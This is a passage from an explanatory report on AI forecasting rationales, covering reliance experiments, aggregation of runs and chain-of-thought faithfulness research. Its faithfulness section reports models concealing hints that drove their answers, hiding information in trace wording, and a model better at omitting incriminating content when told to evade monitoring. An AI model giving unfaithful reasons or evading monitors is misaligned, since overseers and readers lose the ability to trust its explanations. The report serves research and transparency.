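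An AI judge then ranked ten elements of the Good Judgment Project's checklist by how prominent they were in each final rationale. The largest meaningful difference was in "pre-mortems", in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. These ranked among the top three elements in 38% of the stronger system's rationales but only 10% of the Opus agent's. Other perspectives and "wildcards", unlikely events that would upset the forecast, were also more prominent in the stronger system's rationales. This fits the finding that extreme confidence is a bad sign in human forecasters. However, the stronger system's rationales follow their own template, which may explain some of the difference instead of better thinking.

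Adding forecasting tips to a prompt doesn't reliably improve forecasts. Tips improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.129 when it worked from research that others had gathered. The Opus agent, which did its own research, scored 0.131 with or without them. If the tips made the Opus agent's rationales look more careful, readers would have been wrong to trust its forecasts more for that reason.

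Expert human forecasters also reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, chosen because they scored worst or fell furthest behind the stronger system's. They found significant errors of strategic reasoning in only 24, counting just the errors that the agent repeated when run again. Some of the other 106 were presumably reasonable forecasts with unlucky outcomes. Others may have contained mistakes that the experts could not see, and we can't tell how many from the outcomes alone.

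In two cases, the trace showed something that the rationale did not. One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The agent's forecast was 72%, the stronger system's was 30%, and no such strike took place. The agent's rationale relied on a warning from the union's president that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The president had also said that the union would meet first to decide whether to go ahead. The trace shows that the agent noted this condition during its research but left it out of the rationale.

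The other question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed environmental bill. The agent gave 30%, and the house passed the bill twelve days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. The rationale never mentioned the summit. An expert on Brazil could have noticed that omission from the rationale alone, but not the reason for it. In the trace, the agent ran 17 searches about the bill and none about the climate or the summit. In a second run, the agent came across the summit and still gave only 35%. A developer would have to see the traces to know that the first run needed better research and the second needed better judgment.

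Traces are too long to be practical for most readers, since a typical forecast in BTF-2 involves 80,000 to 200,000 tokens (word fragments). They are also an imperfect record. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) warns that a trace can look clean even when the model used knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

### When the readers are other models

Another model can read all of this text, and comparing its accuracy before and after directly tests whether the reasons are useful. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's probabilities and reasons, and forecast again. They measured accuracy by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When three different models worked from the same information, reading the others' forecasts reduced the log loss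 of their median forecast by 4%, but groups of three copies of the same model did not improve.

The improvement is small and may be due to chance. Schneider and Schramm tested four set-ups, and a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.07. The models also saw numbers and reasons together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared sharing reasons with and without probabilities. Three copies of one model read the same documents about 250 prediction-market questions and then exchanged views. When they shared both probabilities and reasons, their disagreement shrank by about three quarters and their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.1815. That is worse than the 0.1782 they would have scored by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions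 that resolved as Yes. When they shared reasons and sources but hid the probabilities, the score improved to 0.1649. Seeing each other's probabilities seems to have made the copies converge too quickly.

On a second set of 231 questions, however, hiding the numbers made almost no difference (0.2433 against 0.2426). Giving each copy some documents that the others had not read did help, lowering the score to 0.2212. Reasons are more valuable when they contain information the reader lacks, and a model's own argument gives it little new information.

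*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result. An AI system that answers questions separately can contradict itself, for instance by giving a candidate a better chance of winning by at least five points than of winning by at least one. The researchers generated related questions, collected a forecast and its reasoning for each, and trained a smaller model to read them together and revise the probabilities. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. When they gave the model only the questions and probabilities, without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

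The text therefore contained useful information that the numbers did not. But the "reasoning" included evidence from web searches, so the benefit may have come from facts rather than the quality of the arguments. The reader also needed training on questions with known outcomes. A language model given the same task without this training removed the contradictions but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

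A company can get these benefits privately by giving rationales to its own models and publishing only the improved probability. Publishing the rationales would let outsiders do the same with forecasts from several companies, which are likely to differ more in their evidence than forecasts from one company's models.

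## How people in a hiring experiment used an AI's prediction after seeing its reasoning

Readers have no special training in using an AI's reasoning, but they sometimes know things the AI does not. A lobbyist may know how a committee plans to vote, and an employee may know that a product is running late. A published forecast is most useful to them if they can combine it with what they know. Seeing the AI's reasoning could help them do this by showing what the AI left out. It could also lead to overreliance, where they accept the AI's answer when their own information should have led them to reject it.

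In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a hidden formula used these ratings to decide whether to hire them. Personality fit mattered most, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a hire by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. Participants had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions and earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

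For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) saw only education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Nobody told them whether they had been right. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

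One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs. The researchers produced both texts by having a model condense Gemini's reasoning trace into a short first-person account, and for the longer version they asked it for three reasons that supported the decision. The results therefore apply more directly to the rationales that forecasting companies publish than to full traces, which contain more doubts and dead ends.

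| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained in the second half | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups became much more accurate once they could see personality fit, but the groups that saw reasoning gained less. Extensive reasoning reduced the benefit people got from their extra information by about a sixth. They knew that the AI lacked the most important rating, but they still agreed with it more often than people who saw no reasoning did.

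In the first half of the experiment, participants had no information that the AI lacked. Seeing its reasoning made them agree slightly more often with the AI, which was better at the task than they were, and Chen and colleagues report modest gains in accuracy. Many readers of a public forecast also have no information to add. For example, someone who has never followed Nigerian labour disputes will usually do better by accepting a good system's probability than by adjusting it.

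The reasoning groups' accuracy improved less in the second half, but they started from a higher level, so they did not necessarily end up less accurate. Their initial advantage was probably small, however. Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI in the first half by 2.0 points. If it only turned some disagreements into agreements, it could have raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, even if the AI was always right. At least 1.2 points of the 3.2-point difference in gains would then come from lower accuracy in the second half. Extensive reasoning therefore probably made people with private information one to three points less accurate than the bare recommendation would have, though this estimate does not allow for chance.

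Careful readers could have found a weakness in the reasoning. In one example, the AI's reasoning was that a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience should not get the job because the employer had once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. But the ten past cases included two people with identical ratings for education and experience, one hired and one rejected. Something else had affected those decisions, and participants in the second half could see what it probably was.

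### Anchoring and persuasion

The AI's recommendation could have pulled participants' second answers towards it. Chen and colleagues say that their design rules out this anchoring because participants made a decision before seeing the AI's, but that shows only that the AI did not influence their first answer. Anchoring is still unlikely to explain differences between the three groups, because all of them saw a recommendation and any pull from it alone should have been about the same in each. The groups differed in whether they saw reasons.

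The remaining explanation is persuasion. Because three paragraphs of reasoning had no more effect than one, Chen and colleagues think that people treated the presence of reasoning as a sign that the AI was reliable. That is plausible, but the single paragraph may have contained the most convincing argument. A fourth group shown irrelevant text would have helped to separate these explanations. Earlier research does suggest that even justifications without content can affect trust, according to *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026).

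*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language resembling human deliberation encourages people to see an AI as a thinking mind, and that they let it decide if they also believe this mind is more capable than their own. The paper concludes that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons, but it doesn't test its theory experimentally. The hiring results are consistent with the theory, since the AI's reasoning used phrases such as "I notice", but nobody tested the same reasons in impersonal language. Following the paper's advice would also remove the benefit that people got in the first half.

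Anchoring and persuasion need different remedies. A publisher could reduce anchoring by hiding the number until readers have made their own estimate. If the problem is that the reasons persuade readers, they will need different reasons or help checking them.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people who receive an AI's advice without reasons may stay close to their existing beliefs, and may respond differently depending on whether the advice confirms them. Some of the extra agreement that reasons produce could therefore correct a tendency to ignore good advice. In the second half of the hiring experiment, however, the extra agreement seems to have done more harm than good.

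### Whether explanations improve decisions elsewhere

Among 2026 trials, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a forecast alone with a forecast and its rationale. The researchers asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

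People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but no style of explanation made them significantly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in agreement came from cases in which the AI was wrong, even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. They had the same information as the AI, as in the first half of the hiring experiment, where showing reasons did help. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive increased agreement less than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them suspicious.

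These participants predicted outcomes that were already on record. None of the experiments described here used real future events to compare a probability alone with the same probability plus a rationale.

Explanations should be especially helpful for logic problems, because readers can check each step against the text. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify it only when doing so takes little effort. Even so, results on logic problems conflict. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got five right. Summaries of the AI's reasoning increased trust but did not improve performance. Full reasoning traces made performance worse, but they came from a different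 model, so their length may not be the only cause.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on the same kind of problem. People answered 72.5% of questions correctly when they saw the AI's explanation and 48.5% when they saw only its answer, while the AI alone scored 60%. Even with the explanation, people found the right answer less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Based on its test statistics, the study appears to have had fewer than 100 participants, so the larger study by Fernandes and colleagues probably deserves more weight. Neither result transfers easily to a forecast about next year, because readers cannot verify such a forecast by working through the text.

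### Which mistakes people notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. They put deliberate mistakes into its reasoning about moral situations, each shown in a picture with a short text. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
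|---|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers were much worse at noticing omissions than other errors. The true detection rate is probably lower than 39.4%, since some people also reported errors in reasoning that had none. The question also prompted everyone to look for mistakes, which ordinary readers may not do. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in the models' unedited reasoning, and that models asked to check that reasoning also missed omissions more often than other errors.

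The flaws in FutureSearch's rationales about the Nigerian strike and the Brazilian bill were both omissions, which a general reader can't spot from the text alone. A list of the facts that the system found but left out would have revealed the omission about the strike, but not the one about the bill, because the agent's research had missed the climate summit.

Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds of readers reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral language, but did not significantly change their trust in the system or their agreement with it. Publishers could therefore make errors easier to spot by removing these phrases. The experiment is a limited guide to forecasting, partly because moral questions have no agreed answers. Every participant also saw some reasoning, so the experiment did not measure how much they would have trusted a verdict without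 it.

### What sources add

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI's answer. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people answered correctly. Its last two columns use these results to estimate overall accuracy with a weaker and a stronger AI, assuming that people would respond to both AIs in the same way.

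| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 50% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People do best with sources alone when the AI is weak, but with both sources and explanations once it is right more than about 57% of the time. This threshold doesn't apply to forecasts, because a probability is not simply right or wrong. But readers still lose less by deferring to a more accurate system, unless they have information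 it lacks.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. They were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, though people who click may also be more careful in general. The links may have made answers look more credible, but that alone would have made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so some people must have found information that contradicted the AI.

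Sources may help less with forecasts than in this experiment, where the links were mostly accurate and often conflicted with the AI's wrong answers. A forecasting system's sources are the material it based the forecast on, so they will more often support it. Readers who check them can find that the system misread a document, but they can't see which relevant documents it missed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes, in its review of earlier experiments, that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

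People look at evidence more often when they do not have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two documents available in the same window. Only three people never opened a document. Seeing an explanation made people less likely to open every document. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

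The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. People used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an ordinary one and 32.1% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to evidence may prevent explanations from causing overreliance, but the experiment could not test this because every group had the evidence. With 208 participants, it could also easily have missed an effect as small as the four points in the hiring experiment. And people who doubted a verdict could choose to "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

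Kim and colleagues also found that contradictions in an explanation helped people reject wrong answers. In answering the question about South America, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Editing a rationale to read smoothly could remove one of the few warnings that ordinary readers notice. It would be better to check rationales for contradictions and then revise the forecast or point the contradictions out to readers.

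### Why a poor forecasting assistant still helped

A trial with real forecasting questions shows why it would be a mistake to avoid all but very good AI advice, even though the experiments so far might suggest doing so. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) had 991 people forecast six quantities for late December, including a stock index, the number of commercial flights and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Everyone could talk to an AI assistant while they worked.

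One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the principles of superforecasting. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a weaker model that did not make forecasts. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

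When the researchers asked each assistant directly for its forecasts, the poor assistant's were further from the truth than the good assistant's on all six questions. For example, the poor assistant overestimated the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, and the good one by 20%.

Much of the surprising result comes from one question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Many people seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast in the group with the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups' medians, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to remove the question only after seeing the data, but the confusion is a sensible reason for removing it.

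Even then, the poor assistant was helpful. People who don't know how many commercial flights operate in a day can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while the poor assistant's estimate was only 46% too high. On the rouble question, where the current exchange rate gives anyone a good starting point, people with the poor assistant did slightly worse than the control group, though this may be chance.

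AI advice can improve people's forecasts even when they rely on it too much. Suppose someone's own estimate would be off by 10, the AI's by 5, and a careful combination of the two by 3. A person who copies the AI halves their error but discards information that could have reduced it further. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the improvement over people with a much weaker assistant, while Chen and colleagues measured how much people gained from information that only they had, so both results can be true of the same person.

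The forecasting trial provides little evidence on whether to publish reasoning, because participants could ask the assistant for numbers, arguments or both in conversation, and no group received only a number. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show how people would have done alone. Existing data from the Good Judgment Project could help show whether reading rationales improves forecasts. Its raters saw rationales without probabilities and could then revise their own forecasts, but Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse whether the revisions improved accuracy.

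### Asking readers to decide first

A common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that this kind of intervention may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. Everyone in the hiring experiment decided first, and the AI's reasoning still influenced their final decisions. Because no one skipped this step, the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

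Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning, as well as their answer, before they read the AI's reasoning. In the hiring experiment, this might have meant writing "strong personality fit, which the AI can't see." The proposal is sensible, but they didn't test it. Participants who saw a full trace could form a tentative answer before revealing the AI's answer, but only after reading its reasoning.

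Warnings are easier to add, and according to research reviewed in *PaperTrail* (2026), simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. Marking uncertain words reduces overreliance, but it often slows people down and does not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. The hiring experiment gives a reason to doubt general warnings, since participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and still deferred to it too much.

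Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the AI ask people what they know before it makes a final recommendation. FutureSearch's customers can already add their own facts to a question, as in the example of the firm forecasting its subscriber numbers, but readers of a published forecast can't. A public page could let them add a fact and run the forecast again, but somebody would have to pay for each run, and the colds forecast cost $8. Organisations with their own experts could more cheaply record the experts' estimates before showing them the AI's rationale, then use a formula to combine those estimates with the AI's, so that the experts' knowledge would still count even if the rationale persuaded them to disregard it.

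## Whether an AI's stated reasons are the ones behind its forecast

A reader who adjusts an AI forecast for something it missed assumes that the published reasons show what went into it. Suppose FutureSearch's system put the chance of halving colds at 7% mainly because ambitious medical projects usually fail, but then wrote about budgets and nasal sprays to give a fuller explanation. A donor who doubled the budget would expect the forecast to rise, but it might not change. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers have several ways to test it, but they have mostly used exam questions rather than forecasts.

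### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning traces do so.

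The best-known early results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic tested two models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

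Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions. Another AI model judged that the trace showed the answer depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Most of this apparently large improvement over the 2025 results may come from differences between the tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% on the first test and 74.8% on the second. Young's test used more explicit hints and more generous judging, and the model itself may have changed between the two tests.

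The rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint. The table leaves out one kind, which reordered the options instead of adding text.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
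| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Forecasting systems rarely find stolen answer keys, but they often encounter expert opinions and earlier forecasts, the two influences acknowledged least in models' stated reasoning. A system can pick these up from a prediction market's price or, in FutureSearch's case, from a store of factors from past forecasts. A system that found a market price of 30% could forecast 31% and then write a rationale about opinion polls that leaves out the price.

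A model can also mention an influence without admitting that it relied on it. When Young used a looser method that counted keyword matches, the acknowledgment rate for the expert's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many traces evidently mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Similarly, a rationale could list a market price among its sources without showing how closely the forecast followed it.

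The lowest rate in the table may be somewhat too low. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, and some of the new answers will match the hinted option by chance. If this happened in 2% of the runs with the "earlier conversation" hint, it would account for about 120 of the 650 switched answers. The hint would not have influenced those answers, so there would have been nothing to disclose in their traces.

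Young also compared the traces with the answers that users see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint, but the prompt only asked them to select an option, and many answers may have been too short to explain anything. A forecasting system that has to write a rationale might do better. Still, a published rationale is part of the answer, so a high faithfulness rate for traces doesn't show that rationales are faithful. The difference between traces and answers matters to companies such as Mantic, whose experimental combination of models includes a version of gpt-oss-120b.

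### What newer tests have found

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as another AI that read the entire reasoning trace. The hint's effect was therefore at least partly predictable before the reasoning began. That doesn't prove the reasoning was irrelevant, since a model inclined to trust the hint might still have needed to work through the question.

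Hint tests mainly catch explanations that a model makes up to justify an answer it has already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways a trace can mislead. A model may need to write the text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can look for this by altering or deleting steps to see whether the answer gets worse. A model may also hide information in its choice of words, which researchers can look for by paraphrasing the trace. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports tests that cover all of these problems.

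The partial results that the companies report are mixed. In 2025, Anthropic said it had no workable tests dedicated to faithfulness for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. It now publishes scores for unfaithful thinking, which show that the problem persists but is less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so it has less need to write down the true basis of an answer.

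OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Forecasting systems aren't given that instruction, so the findings are better evidence of what a trace could conceal than of what is concealed in an ordinary forecast.

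Training can make models more open about what influences their answers. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model changed its verdict on a moral question to match a user's opinion without mentioning that opinion. After training, it gave its own reasons for the opposite verdict, then stated that it was deferring to the user. A forecasting company could use similar training to make its system disclose when it is following a market.

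Whether larger models are more faithful depends on the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose changes to a text that would reverse their own answers, then checked whether the changes worked. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young found almost no relationship between models' size and how often they acknowledged hints. The newest model's rationale is therefore not necessarily the most faithful one.

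### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to what readers of forecasts need. If an explanation shows how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The researchers asked 18 models to make predictions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Other models then guessed how each of the 18 would judge a slightly different patient or employee, first without its explanation and then with it.

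The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers guess correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has provided a fifth of the possible gain. This share ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

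Between 5% and 15% of explanations were also so misleading that all five observers guessed incorrectly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle was a respectable argument, and nobody could have found the problem by examining it without also seeing the answer to the swapped case.

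The same method would work on forecasts. If the stated reason for a low probability of success is a small budget, a researcher could change the input to a much larger budget, run the forecast again and see whether the probability rises. None of the tests described here applied the method to questions about real future events.

### When several runs produce one number

Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not fully explain many published forecasts, because systems combine several runs and then adjust the result. Suppose a system forecasts three times whether a finance minister will leave office this year:

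| Run | Main reason | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | The governing coalition needs the minister's party | 30% |
| B | About a third of the country's finance ministers leave in any given year | 35% |
| C | A newspaper reports that prosecutors are preparing charges | 60% |

The median is 35%. Suppose the system then recalibrates it by multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, which raises the odds to the power of 1.5. The odds fall from about 0.54 (0.35 ÷ 0.65) to about 0.40, which is a probability of 28%. The published forecast is lower than the forecast from any run, and none of the three arguments supports it.

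The publisher now has to choose a rationale. Run B produced the median, but its argument supports 35%, not the published 28%. The published figure would be 28% whether run C had produced 36% or 99%, but a merged rationale would mention the possible charges, and readers would reasonably assume that these had raised the forecast in proportion to their importance.

Readers would also struggle to predict from a merged rationale how the forecast would change if a reason turned out to be wrong. If the newspaper retracted its story and run C fell to 40%, the published forecast would stay at 28%. If run C fell to 25% instead, the median would become 30% and the published forecast 22%. Readers can work out these effects only if they know the separate forecasts and the formula.

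This problem is much easier to solve than unfaithful reasoning, because the publisher knows exactly how it combined and adjusted the numbers. It could show each run's probability beside that run's main reason, then state the median and the adjustment. It could also explain that it made the adjustment because the system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, which is a good reason but not one about the event being forecast.

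In some systems, including Cassi's, a final model reads the earlier reasoning and makes its own forecast. It can write a single rationale for that forecast, but the rationale may not accurately describe how the model weighed the earlier arguments. Any later recalibration still needs a separate explanation.

### A 6% risk of catastrophe

A median forecast can leave a lot unexplained when the stakes are high, as the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced this dashboard in September. The dashboard uses four leading AI models to forecast disasters, including a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. At launch, the forecast probability of such a catastrophe by the end of 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from human experts who had answered a similar question a few months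 earlier.

The 6% is the median of four forecasts, which ranged from 1.5%, by Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, by GPT-6 Astra. The other two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The median of four forecasts is normally the average of the middle two, so the models may all have given numbers other than 6%. The middle two must add up to 12%, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%.

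Three of the models therefore gave broadly similar forecasts, while Opus 5's was close to the human experts'. The institute reports each model's forecast separately, which is more informative than the 6% alone. But the launch post includes no explanation of why one model's estimate was five times another's. The gap might come from different assumptions about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how well governments will respond, or how likely a disaster is to kill so many people, and each possibility would suggest a different policy.

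A single rationale for the 6% would hide this disagreement. Readers could compare the arguments if each of the four forecasts appeared with its own rationale. They would still need to be cautious, because the developer of the model that gave the highest forecast says the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

The headline forecast can also change because the models behind it change. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family, so newer models will replace older ones. Suppose the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%. If a new model that gave 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to 7% without any news about the risk. A note on the dashboard identifying the replaced model would explain the rise better than any model's rationale could.

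AIRO does publish another kind of explanation. The institute asked each model to forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later, and then to assume an outcome at the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under that assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This shows how much one factor matters to the forecasts without relying on the models to describe their own reasoning. However, AI systems have been worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, and nobody can score these forecasts against a record of past catastrophes.

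Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose a design that gives reasons more chance to shape the result. A model plays several experts, who share their rationales and revise their estimates over repeated rounds. The final estimates should then reflect an exchange of arguments as well as a calculation. However, the experts may become less independent, as happened when copies of one model read each other's forecasts and converged too quickly.

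### What the AI companies let users see

A forecasting company that wanted to publish full reasoning traces usually could not, because the companies that supply the leading models don't release them.

| Company | What users of its hosted models can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary written by a different model, hidden by default on newer models |
| OpenAI | No reasoning text, but an optional summary |
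| Google | A summary, if the user requests it |

Anthropic showed the full text of Claude Sonnet 3.7's reasoning but switched to summaries with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, says that summaries preserve the key ideas while "preventing misuse". Several newer models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. Hiding the summary by default is meant to make responses start sooner.

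OpenAI tells developers that its models' reasoning "tokens are not visible", although customers pay for them. Its documentation, as quoted in the developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, says that an optional summary can help with debugging and understanding the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* also says that the system outputs only a summary of the reasoning, and recommends reading it when a model gives an unexpected response.

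Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the full text of reasoning traces. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The first reason applies to every trace. The second is weak for a forecast about colds or a finance minister, but the companies apply one policy to all subjects.

These policies add another step between the forecast and its readers. A model computes an answer and writes a trace, a different model summarises the trace, and the forecasting system writes a rationale that may combine several runs. Any of these steps can leave out the consideration that mattered most. FutureSearch's records of an agent's intermediate thoughts exposed the omission about the Nigerian strike, but the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so even those records presumably contained no more than a summary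 of any hidden reasoning.

Forecasting companies can get full traces by using open-weight models, though they may lose some accuracy. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers of the leading models compromise by giving raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. The evaluation organisation METR has already received them from several developers under agreed terms. A similar arrangement would let an auditor check a forecasting company's rationales without competitors seeing the traces, but the company would need its model supplier's cooperation.

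### Whether unfaithful reasons are still useful

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the system reached its forecast. Nancy Lacore's candidacy was public record, so it didn't matter whether Preseen's system had relied on it or found it afterwards. Nor does it matter how the system arrived at a good argument, just as people can judge whether the steps of a mathematical proof are valid without knowing how the mathematician thought of it.

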